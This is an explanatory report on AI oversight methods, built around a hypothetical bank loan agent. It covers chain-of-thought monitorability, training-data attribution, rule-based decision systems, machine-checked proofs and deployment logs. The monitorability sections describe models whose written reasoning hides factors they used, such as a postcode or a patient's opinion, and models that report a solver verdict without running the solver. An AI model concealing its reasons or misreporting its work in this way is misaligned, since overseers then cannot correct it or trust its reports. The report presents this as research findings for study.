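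The claim that Astra uses recurrent depth comes from a report in The Information, a technology publication, in early September 2026, just before the model's release. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that OpenAI had used the technique, according to Gizmodo. He promised more details of the architecture later. Kahn adds that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. None of these reports gives the number of layers or loops, so outsiders cannot do the calculation above for Astra.

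Several critics worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until the text no longer contained anything important. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project raised this concern with Pachocki and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. *Loss of Oversight*, a summary of AISI's report from May 2026, records that experts disagree about whether such designs will become dominant.

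### Why Astra's reasoning became less informative

OpenAI reports a substantial decrease in monitorability for Astra. In tests where nobody asked the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the reasoning usually got less information about Astra than about GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none, so the evidence that the monitor needed was often missing or weaker.

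When OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the tests but remained in two others. In one of those two, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but the reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of that opinion. Anthropic had found the same kind of omission with hints. This suggests that making Astra write more would solve only part of the problem.

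Other evidence about Astra partly made up for the loss. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, in some tests because Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But a monitor that saw everything still generally did worse with Astra. AISI found that people could usually understand Astra's reasoning, although it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning.

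Some models can also shape their written reasoning when told to, which researchers call controllability. OpenAI found more of it in Astra than in Sol. The company is quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause the increase, and fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the written reasoning in training. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, went further and attributed the whole decline in monitorability to greater capability, not architecture. The commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* objects that OpenAI overlooked another possible cause. Recent training data may contain many descriptions of how AI companies monitor their models' reasoning, and a model could learn from them.

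OpenAI published a broader study of the causes that November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Its researchers did not measure monitorability directly. They used two substitutes, what a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes, and looked at four influences:

| Influence | Effect the researchers found |
|---|---|
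| Pretraining | Models that predict text better also do better without written reasoning |
| Architecture | Some changes improve performance without written reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the text |
| Training data written by models | Can increase control over the text |

The researchers measured prediction by perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Developers mainly want lower perplexity from pretraining, so this part of the problem is a side effect of ordinary progress. Even if a company gave up looping, each new model might still need less text.

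The architecture result is consistent with the system card, which ruled out architecture only as a cause of greater control over the text. But the result makes Korbak's broader claim harder to accept without separate figures for Astra, because a change that improves silent reasoning also leaves a monitor with less to read.

The result for reinforcement learning seems to conflict with OpenAI's earlier work. In 2025 the company followed two of its largest training runs and found that average monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly level, although on some tasks that required little reasoning, the text became shorter and monitorability fell. The two studies also measured different things. Greater control over the text is only an indirect sign of risk, and in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at avoiding monitors. The evidence that reinforcement learning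 makes models harder to monitor is therefore weaker than the evidence that better models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

### What training on the text does to it

Rewarding or punishing a model for what its written reasoning contains is the most direct way to spoil that reasoning as evidence. Suppose the bank's supplier finds that its model sometimes writes "the postcode suggests a bad risk" and trains it with a penalty whenever a grader sees such a sentence. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer using the postcode or by no longer mentioning it, and the second may be much easier to learn. The reasoning would look better either way, so an examiner could no longer tell from the text whether the model still used the postcode.

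This is why OpenAI aims not to grade reasoning text during reinforcement learning. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally graded this text while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. Its analyses showed no clear reduction in monitorability, but OpenAI said that it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure and that enough of this pressure should eventually degrade the text. An outside reviewer broadly agreed, writing in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of his concern about the accident. A small amount of such grading therefore seems to do little harm, though nobody has established how much is safe.

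Some developers deliberately apply far more pressure. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT*, a survey of models with public weights, describes a model whose reasoning was trained heavily against a reward model, a second network that scores text. The reward model gave longer reasoning higher scores, so the model being trained learned to write more of it, and the developers had to keep correcting the scores. A bank that picked this model for its detailed reasoning could be misled, because some of the detail was there only to earn a higher score.

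Training can also shape the written reasoning indirectly. If developers limit the number of tokens or penalize their use in training, they reward a model for writing less. A model may also learn to avoid reasoning that tends to lead to a low score, even if no grader reads it.

### Design choices that keep the text useful

A developer can hide the reasoning from graders and score only the results. The supplier in the postcode example could rerun applications with different postcodes and penalise the model when its verdict changes. The model would then gain nothing by merely leaving the postcode out of its reasoning.

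Developers can also keep models reliant on written reasoning by using fewer loops, smaller models and generous limits on the length of reasoning. These measures move more of the work into the text, but they require more compute or sacrifice some capability. They work best for long tasks. A model can detect a missed payment with so little computation that no realistic limit on depth would force it to write that step down.

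Another option is to train models to be open about their reasons even when they could stay silent. Many of the experts consulted for *Loss of Oversight* thought this training could eventually become central to oversight, but most of the methods are at an early stage. They also carry the risk just described, since a grader that rewards frank-sounding reasoning is still grading the text. Researchers would have to plant known influences, as in the hint experiments, to find out whether a model had become more open or only sounded that way.

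Because these properties can change during training, developers need to measure them repeatedly. One model's score is a poor guide to its successor's, as the difference between Sol and Astra shows. The Redwood study recommends that companies also track what each model can do without written reasoning, and its tests are inexpensive to run.

The bank has fewer options if it rents its model, but it can ask what the supplier will let it see. Some suppliers provide only summaries of the model's reasoning, which can omit important parts and may not always appear. When AISI tested Astra through the customer interface, up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated security tasks.

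## Tracing an output back to its training data

A model produces its activations and written reasoning during a single run, but the tendencies behind them come from training. Suppose the loan agent's letter says the applicant must wait 90 days before reapplying, but the bank has no such rule. To trace this claim, an engineer can ask whether the training data contains the same words, which training passages resemble the sentence, or which passages caused it, meaning that the model would not have written it without them.

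The three searches can give different answers. A website may contain the exact sentence even though the model learned the claim from hundreds of other pages. A page explaining that applicants need not wait 90 days would closely resemble the false claim but would probably make the model less likely to produce it. A Spanish text about another lender's waiting period could have contributed to the claim without sharing a word with the letter. Developers call all three kinds of search training-data attribution, although only the last is about what caused the output.

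### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the complete training data of OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading all of it for every answer would take too long, so the researchers sort it in advance.

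They sort the text by its suffixes, meaning every stretch that starts at some token and runs to the end. If the training data were just "the bank declined the loan", the sorted list would be:

1. bank declined the loan
2. declined the loan
3. loan
4. the bank declined the loan
5. the loan

To look up "the loan officer", the software finds where the phrase would belong in this list, just after the fifth entry. The longest match must be at the start of one of the neighbouring entries, and here it is "the loan". Each comparison halves the part of the list still to search, so searching 4.6 trillion entries takes only about 42 comparisons.

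OLMoTrace searches the training data for text that matches the model's answer, starting from every position in the answer, and keeps the longest matches. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 matches. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

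In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool found the same words in the training data and linked to a web page containing them, so a reader could judge whether the page was reliable. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output is true.

Finding no match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace and a competing method on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens but fell far behind the other method on fragments longer than 15, because every new name breaks the match. A search for identical text could therefore miss a program that a model had reproduced almost line for line.

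### Searching for similar passages

A similarity search can find a training passage that makes the same point as an output in different words. For Steerling-8B, the language model with a concept layer, Madsen and colleagues stored an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers, for each of about 11 billion training passages. Passages with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. The embeddings come from the smaller model that labelled the passages with concepts, so a learned conversion must translate Steerling-8B's output into the same form before the search.

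The software scales every list to the same magnitude. To compare two passages, it multiplies the matching entries in their lists and adds the products. A higher total means the passages are more similar. To avoid comparing an output with all 11 billion lists, the software divides them into groups and searches only the most promising groups. It also compresses each list from 4,096 bytes to 64, but the index still takes up 808 gigabytes.

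Madsen and colleagues tested the index by using 1,000 of its own passages as search queries. The passage itself appeared among the top ten results in 96.8 per cent of cases, which shows that compression does little harm to the search. Guide Labs promised in its release post to show which training data "drove" an output, but only retraining the model without the retrieved passages could establish that.

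Similarity search can also fail to find a known source. In *DataDignity* (2026), one such search ranked the true source first for 45 per cent of plain queries but only 3 per cent of indirect ones.

### Estimating what would change without an example

The direct way to find out whether a training example mattered is to remove it, train the model again and compare the outputs. For OLMo, this would take 3.2 billion training runs to cover every document. Influence functions, which statisticians developed for simpler models and Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

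influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the output to explain, and L is the loss. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(z), the gradient of the training loss, shows how the loss on the training example would change if each weight increased slightly. It measures how hard the example pulls on the weights.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, a table of how quickly the gradients change as the weights move. It converts the loss of that pull into a change in the weights.
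- ∇L(z′), the gradient of the test loss, converts the change in the weights into a change in the loss on the output. The raised ᵀ means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in the test loss after removing z.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, and predicts θ missed payments for every borrower, with a loss of (θ − actual number)². Its training data are 100 borrowers who missed an average of 2 payments, including one who missed 12, so training sets θ to 2. For a new borrower who missed 1 payment, the test loss is (2 − 1)² = 1. To trace this loss back to the borrower who missed 12 payments, we ask how it would change if that borrower were removed from the training data.

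The gradient of this loss is 2 × (θ − actual number). That gives 2 × (2 − 12) = −20 for the training example and 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 for the new borrower. The gradient rises by 2 whenever θ rises by 1, so the Hessian is 2 and its inverse is ½. The influence is

2 × ½ × (−20) = −20

and dividing by 100 gives −0.20. The formula therefore predicts that the test loss will fall from 1 to 0.80. Actual retraining would set θ to 188/99, or about 1.90, and the loss would be 0.81. The estimate is close because one borrower in a hundred moves θ only slightly.

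### Making the formula work for large models

For a model with 8 billion weights, each gradient has 8 billion entries and the Hessian has 64 billion billion. No computer could store this table, let alone invert it. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three methods that avoid computing the full Hessian. GradSim ignores the Hessian and compares the gradients directly. TrackStar estimates a substitute for it from the gradients. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with two smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to two million.

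All three methods in this study compared compressed gradients. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compresses gradients to a single bit per number. These methods still require computing a gradient for every example, and TrackStar and K-FAC need another pass through the data to estimate the Hessian. To save compute, Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of about 5 million sentences instead of the full training set.

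The formula also assumes that training has found the weights with the lowest possible loss. Developers usually stop training before that point, and the standard mathematical corrections for this change what the formula estimates. Researchers therefore need to check influence scores against models they have retrained.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

Researchers usually check influence scores by removing a random 1 per cent of the training data, retraining the model and recording the loss on a chosen output. They repeat this with many random subsets, then correlate the scores' predicted ranking of the removals with the actual ranking by loss. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, while 0 means the predictions are no better than chance.

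*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates influence exactly by working backwards through every step of training, instead of approximating the Hessian. It fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, because two runs on the same data can otherwise produce different models by chance. For a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for older methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, it was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing.

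This accuracy takes three to five times as much compute per output as training the model, so explaining 1,000 loan refusals would take as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to reduce the compute needed by measuring combinations of outputs together. They used a language model with 92 million weights and checked their scores against 300 retrained models for each amount of data removed. Exact calculations for 500 outputs gave a correlation of 0.995. The correlation fell to 0.55 with a fifth as many backward passes through training, and to 0.39 with a tenth as many.

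Both language-model results cover only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, which in Chen and colleagues' study had 2,048 examples. Neither study calculated the influence of the far larger body of text the models first learned from. Accuracy can also fall when more data is removed at once. For Chen and colleagues' image classifier, the exact method's correlation fell from 0.91 after removing 1 per cent of the data to 0.78 after removing 5 per cent.

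A more demanding check removes the examples that a method ranks highest, to see whether the model then loses the ability. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for factual questions and found a weakness in the ordinary loss. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Once the model has learned a fact well, p may be 0.99, and the factor shrinks the gradient for the token that states the fact to 1 per cent of what it would otherwise be. The document that taught the model the fact can therefore look unimportant.

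Yu and colleagues removed the factor and, where the method allowed, counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The table shows how far accuracy fell after they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. A larger fall means the method found more influential documents.

| Method | Fall with the standard score | Fall with the revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of gradients | 7% | 23% |
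| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC | 30% | 46% |

Some researchers use a check that takes less compute. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes the tail-patch test, which trains the finished model a little more on the selected examples and measures whether the output becomes more likely. An example can pass this test even if it didn't influence the output during the original training, for instance because the model had already learned the same thing from other data. The paper therefore also reports results from a model retrained from scratch without the selected examples.

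### When many examples share the credit

Suppose 50 documents state that applicants must wait 90 days. Removing one leaves 49, so each document's influence may be close to zero even though together they caused the false claim. The same problem arose when an auditor deleted the missed payment from the applicant's file but left it in the customer database.

Yu and colleagues measured this by teaching invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When one document taught each fact, TRAK ranked that document first about 90 per cent of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, fewer than 10 per cent of them appeared in its top 50. For EK-FAC, the corresponding figures were 70 and 45 per cent. The revised scores worked far better, recovering nearly all the documents in the simpler of two tasks.

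Plain word matching also did well throughout because the invented facts contained unique names. An engineer tracing a false claim about a fictitious "Section 14-K notice" should therefore start with a text search.

Real facts are harder to trace because models also learn them indirectly. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia, then trained another after removing the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. The first model had learned about 660 of the tested facts, and the second failed on only 261 of these. The filter may have missed some evidence, but the second model could also have relied on related facts or on how often it had seen each possible answer.

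For those 261 facts, the researchers checked whether influence scores found the removed sentences. At most 26 per cent of the top ten results mentioned both parts of the fact. With K-FAC, about two-thirds mentioned only one part, such as Warsaw without Poland. Such sentences may have helped the model choose "Warsaw", so the scores were not necessarily wrong, but they would be of little use to an engineer looking for the page that taught the model the answer.

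Researchers do not yet know how accuracy changes with model size. Sindlinger and colleagues used at most 5.6 billion tokens of training data, less than an eight-hundredth of OLMo's. They cite a 2025 study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which Ruis and colleagues found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. Ruis and colleagues did not check these results by removing the documents and retraining the models.

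### Data that nobody can trace

Developers train a model in stages, and later stages can change the effect of earlier data. For example, a model might learn from old web forums to treat irregular incomes as a warning sign, then learn from later examples to assess them more carefully. An influence score calculated from the final weights cannot easily separate the two effects.

Reinforcement learning makes the record harder to keep because the model produces its own training examples by attempting tasks. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) scores these attempts with TracIn, which compares gradients at several points during training. Anyone repeating the analysis later would need the attempts and copies of the model from those points, so a supplier that kept only the final weights could not repeat it.

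Even if the archive is complete, the bank cannot search a rented model's training data unless the supplier allows it. Liu and colleagues note that training data are often proprietary. The supplier could run the search for the bank, but the bank would have to trust the result.

Tracing is also incomplete when another model wrote the training text. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write their training documents, so even a perfect trace of Qwen's answers would end at Claude's text. The researchers knew where the facts came from because they had made them up. For ordinary synthetic text, an engineer would have to repeat the trace on the model that wrote it, which may belong to another company and whose training data may no longer exist.

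### Copied text, false claims and loan refusals

Tracing works best for narrow questions about text. If the agent's letter repeats three unusual paragraphs from another lender's website, and the training data contain that page, the obvious explanation is that the agent copied them from its training data. Before concluding this, the engineer should check that the paragraphs were not in the agent's instructions or the applicant's file.

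A developer can also search for contamination, where test questions appear in the training data. AISI raised this possibility about GPT-6 Astra's results on mathematics problems. Finding the same problems in the data would confirm the overlap, but the search could miss reworded versions.

Text and similarity searches can find documents that may be the source of the false 90-day rule. If the rule entered during fine-tuning, the supplier can remove those documents, repeat the fine-tuning and see whether the claim disappears. As a control, it should also repeat the fine-tuning with the same number of randomly chosen documents removed instead.

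The refusal itself depends on the facts in the applicant's file and on what the model learned about income, debt and risk from an enormous number of passages, so it has no comparable source. Even an exact influence score would show only how different training data would change the probability of a refusal. If the applicant learned that a thousand forum posts made "decline" slightly more likely, that would not tell her whether her missed payment or her income decided the case, or give her anything to correct.

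The bank can get a more useful answer about groups of past decisions, especially if it trained a small scoring model on its own loans. If an examiner suspects that one branch treated certain postcodes unfairly, the bank can retrain the model without that branch's decisions and compare the two models' refusals. A small model is quick to retrain, so the bank does not need to estimate the result with an influence function.

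## Moving the decision into code, rules or proofs

The bank can use its language model only to extract the facts and have a short, readable program weigh debt against income, so that it doesn't have to explain how the model would weigh them. This is a neuro-symbolic system, meaning one that combines neural networks with explicit rules. The readable part can be ordinary code, a set of logical rules or a mathematical proof.

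### One rule and two facts

Suppose the bank approves a loan only if the applicant's debt divided by her yearly income is below 0.40. In Prolog, a language in which programmers state facts and rules and an engine works out what follows, the rule would look roughly like this:

approve(X) if debt(X, D) and income(X, I) and D / I < 0.40

The language model reads the file and supplies a debt of 18,000 and an income of 50,000. The engine divides the debt by the income, gets 0.36 and approves the loan. The record contains every step from these figures to the decision, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

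If the model misreads the debt as 28,000, the ratio is 0.56, and the engine applies the rule correctly and refuses the loan. The record shows the 28,000 figure, so the applicant can compare it with her own statements and dispute it. With an ordinary chain of thought, she could not be sure that the figure in the text was the one that decided her case. The record still doesn't show why the model misread the debt, because that happened inside the network.

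The model could also write the rule. If the bank's policy doesn't count mortgages as debt but the model's program does, the bank will wrongly refuse many applicants, and the record of each refusal will show no error. Reading the program can reveal this mistake, but not why the model made it. A lawyer has to check a rule only once, whereas the facts have to be checked in every case.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper from the developer of a system for deciding eligibility, describes using a language model to write the rules once and attach each to a clause of the law. An engine then applies the rules to every case. An auditor can trace a decision to its rule and then to the clause. But the model also chooses the clause, and if its citation is invalid, the software substitutes the passage with the most similar meaning, so the auditor still has to read the clause and compare it with the rule.

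If a program makes the decision but a language model writes the refusal letter, the letter may give a reason the program never used. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) therefore proposes checking whether the reasons in letters explaining public-benefits decisions satisfy the law.

### Tests on tax law

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, used nine sections of US tax law, edited to remove ambiguity, and 100 invented cases that ask how much tax someone owes. Models either calculated the answer themselves or wrote a Prolog program containing the rules and the facts. In another version, people had already translated the law, and the model translated only the case, with five similar solved cases as examples. The system gave no answer if the program failed or ran for more than ten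 seconds. These are the results for two OpenAI models from 2025:

| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, model writes rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5, people write the rules | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| o3, direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3, model writes rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3, people write the rules | 81 | 13 | 6 |

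GPT-5 was correct less often when it wrote the whole program, while o3 was correct more often. Both models gave far fewer wrong answers, partly because a broken program produces no answer. A bank could pass those cases to a clerk. It could also accept an answer only when two methods agree. When GPT-4.1 had to reach the same amount both directly and through the hand-written rules, it got 47 cases right and none wrong, and left 53 for a person.

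*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 12 models, some of them newer, and used hand-written rules throughout. All 12 calculated amounts more accurately through Prolog. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 73 to 88 per cent, and the older GPT-4o's from 10 to 82. But on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a provision applied to someone, all 12 did better when they answered directly.

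Some of the direct answers may have come from memory, because the test has been public since 2020. The researchers therefore changed the figures in both the law and the cases. On yes-or-no questions that involve arithmetic, the models' average fell from 93 to 78 per cent with direct answers, but only from 94 to 92 with Prolog. On amounts, it fell by about 9 points with direct answers and 3 with Prolog. One model, o4-mini, lost about 15 points on amounts with either method, so Prolog does not fully protect against the problem. Still, a bank that lowers its limit from 0.40 to 0.35 can be sure that the engine will use the new number, while a model that answers directly may be influenced by limits it saw in training.

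Translating the law by hand takes a lot of work. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn tax forms and their instructions into programs. The best model alone reached 66 per cent accuracy. The researchers then compared the programs' output, cell by cell, with tax returns that people had prepared, and had the model repair whatever differed. The repaired programs got every cell right on 51 returns held back for testing. This method needs correct worked examples. A bank has plenty of past decisions, but if clerks misapplied the policy in some of them, the repairs would copy their mistakes.

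### Where translation goes wrong

A translation can fail to run, or it can run and mean the wrong thing. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) separates the two:

overall accuracy = share of translations that run × accuracy of those that run

Researchers have largely solved the problem of translations into logic that don't run. The method in *NL2LOGIC* (2026) builds each formula piece by piece and checks the grammar as it goes. About 99 per cent of its translations ran with each of the 13 models tested, compared with 1 to 94 per cent for an earlier method. A translation that runs can still give the wrong answer. If 99 per cent of translations run and 80 per cent of those give the right answer, overall accuracy is 79 per cent.

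Errors of meaning are harder to remove. In *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025), only 1.5 per cent of a small model's programs failed to run, but its accuracy was 54.5 per cent, lower than with an ordinary chain of thought. A common fault was using different names for the same thing, so the solver could not connect two statements about it. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) found that models translated artificial test sentences well but did much worse on problems written by people.

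In *PolicyKG*, Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026) translated 351 of 443 rules from a university's policies (79 per cent) into formal logic. For the other 92, they used a cruder method that skips the logic. They found no rule among the 92 that logic could not express. Most had failed because the sentences were long or contained bulleted lists. The system was also tuned to one kind of document. Its score for distinguishing duties, permissions and prohibitions fell from 0.81 to 0.37 on lease contracts, where "shall be entitled to" grants a permission although "shall" usually marks a duty.

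Other sentences rely on assumptions that nobody wrote down. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) re-examined 400 pairs of contract passages and claims in *Know Your Limits*. In 89 of them, the passage supported or contradicted the claim by lawyers' common sense, but not by strict logic. For example, one contract allows confidential information to be used only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. It seems to follow that nobody may use the information for purposes not stated in the agreement, but this assumes that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

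In the same study, a solver was less accurate than the language model that had written the formulas, for all five models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83 per cent when it judged its own formulas, and the solver scored 75 per cent on the same formulas. However, the models sometimes reported a logical verdict without running the logic, although the researchers had told them to use the solver. A bank should therefore take the verdict directly from the solver, because a model's report that "the rules require a refusal" may be just more written reasoning.

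Translating a formula back into words and comparing the result with the original can catch some errors, such as a missing exception. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) applies this check to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas. The check could miss an error that the model makes when translating in both directions.

Some legal language is vague on purpose. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists "reasonable", "good faith" and "material" as words that are hard to formalise because lawmakers wanted room for context. It describes tax, financial regulation and data protection as much more suitable for code than constitutional interpretation. But even a lending policy may contain a phrase like "without undue hardship". The bank could have the language model fill in a yes-or-no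 field for it, but the program would then only pass on the model's judgement.

### Turning a trained network into a program

If nobody has written down a rule, researchers can try to extract one from a network that already performs the task, a process called distillation. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) trains simpler models to imitate the choices of networks trained by reinforcement learning, then rewrites the simpler models in a common programming language. It uses automatic measures, not tests on people, to estimate how easily a person could work through each program.

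Suppose the bank distils its loan agent into a small decision tree that gives the same verdict on 95 per cent of past applications. As an explanation of the agent, the tree is open to Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations. If the bank replaces the agent with the tree, the tree accounts exactly for every decision, but the other 5 per cent of applicants get a different verdict from the agent's. The bank would have to check whether those verdicts are better or worse.

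Like other readable models, programs become hard to follow as they grow. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) therefore limits its scheduling programs to four levels of nested conditions, although deeper nesting can improve performance. Researchers usually design restricted languages for such programs. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) instead has a language model write the program freely and uses a numerical search to find good values for the program's constants.

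Some skills may not be possible to write as a readable program. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises their mother the way the physicist does. The debt limit can likewise be written as a program, but reading a crumpled payslip is more like recognising a face.

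### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or agreed axioms. The theorem is just as certain if a model found the proof by a process that nobody understands.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

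Even after a perfect check, mathematicians would still need to understand a proof's ideas. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) describes this as a separate step from confirming the proof. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the families. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians said people would need time to understand the results and connect them with existing knowledge.

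A Lean check may not even confirm the proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this with the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0, and asked GPT-6 Astra to translate it into Lean. The model silently used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof that Lean accepted, but the written proof is still wrong.

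Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. One bound in the paper requires four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean statement requires five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong, only that the Lean files don't show it is right. They also argue that no algorithm can decide in general whether a translation preserves the meaning of a mathematical text. That result concerns algorithms that must work for every text, so it doesn't rule out a reliable translation of a single lending rule.

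### Guarantees about behaviour

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

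For the loan agent, the specification might be that the agent sends a refusal only if the recorded ratio is 0.40 or higher. The world model would describe what each database and mail command does. If the agent acts through a program with three branches, and only one contains the command to send a refusal, the verifier has to show that this branch cannot run when the ratio is below 0.40. Such a proof covers every possible applicant, which no number of test cases could do.

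Critics reply that this only moves the problem. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, says that a verified program can still act unsafely if it receives wrong information about its surroundings or if an action has an effect that the world model did not predict. In the misread debt example, the recorded ratio was 0.56 and the proof held, but the bank refused someone who qualified.

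*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the approach deserves serious investment and that no critique so far has shown otherwise, though it does not claim that the approach would solve every risk from AI. This is a reasonable case for research, but it gives a bank nothing to rely on today. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more specific. It proposes that an agent keep comparing its world model with what happens, and collect more data or correct the model when the safety margin becomes too small. That would help with errors that show up quickly, but a lender may never learn that an applicant it refused would have repaid.

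Current results are narrower than the original ambition. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes RoboGuard, which uses a trusted language model to turn safety rules into formal logic. Software then adjusts the robot's plan to satisfy those rules, even if the plan is malicious. Another method checks robot programs one at a time and proves, under stated assumptions, that combinations of them are also safe. Both methods guarantee only that a plan or program meets its specification, which can itself be wrong. In a case study by Ramani and colleagues, GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct grammar, but the study did not establish whether the models had the right meaning.

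ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, has chosen areas where the rules are comparatively clear. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* names balancing the electricity grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. The *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) covers software, and cites an earlier US military programme, HACMS, as evidence that formal methods work outside the laboratory. Software suits these methods because engineers can describe exactly what each instruction does. A bank could use them to prove that its agent's code never sends a refusal without running the debt test, but it would still need someone to compare the extracted debt with the payslips and statements.

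## Records of what a deployed system did

A program that tests the debt ratio can record each step it takes. The rest of the loan agent's work leaves a record only if the software around the model keeps one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists what such software can save, including messages between agents, requests for human approval, the parameters and results of tool calls, and snapshots of the system's state. To reconstruct one refusal, the bank would need at least these records:

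| Record | In the loan case | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, instructions and settings | The exact weights, the bank's prompt, the random seed | Nobody can run the same system again |
| Inputs | The form and payslips as the agent received them | Nobody can tell whether the agent misread a figure or received a wrong one |
| Retrieved documents | The lending policy as it stood that day | The policy may have changed since |
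| Tool calls and results | The database query and the missed payment it returned | Someone may have corrected the database since |
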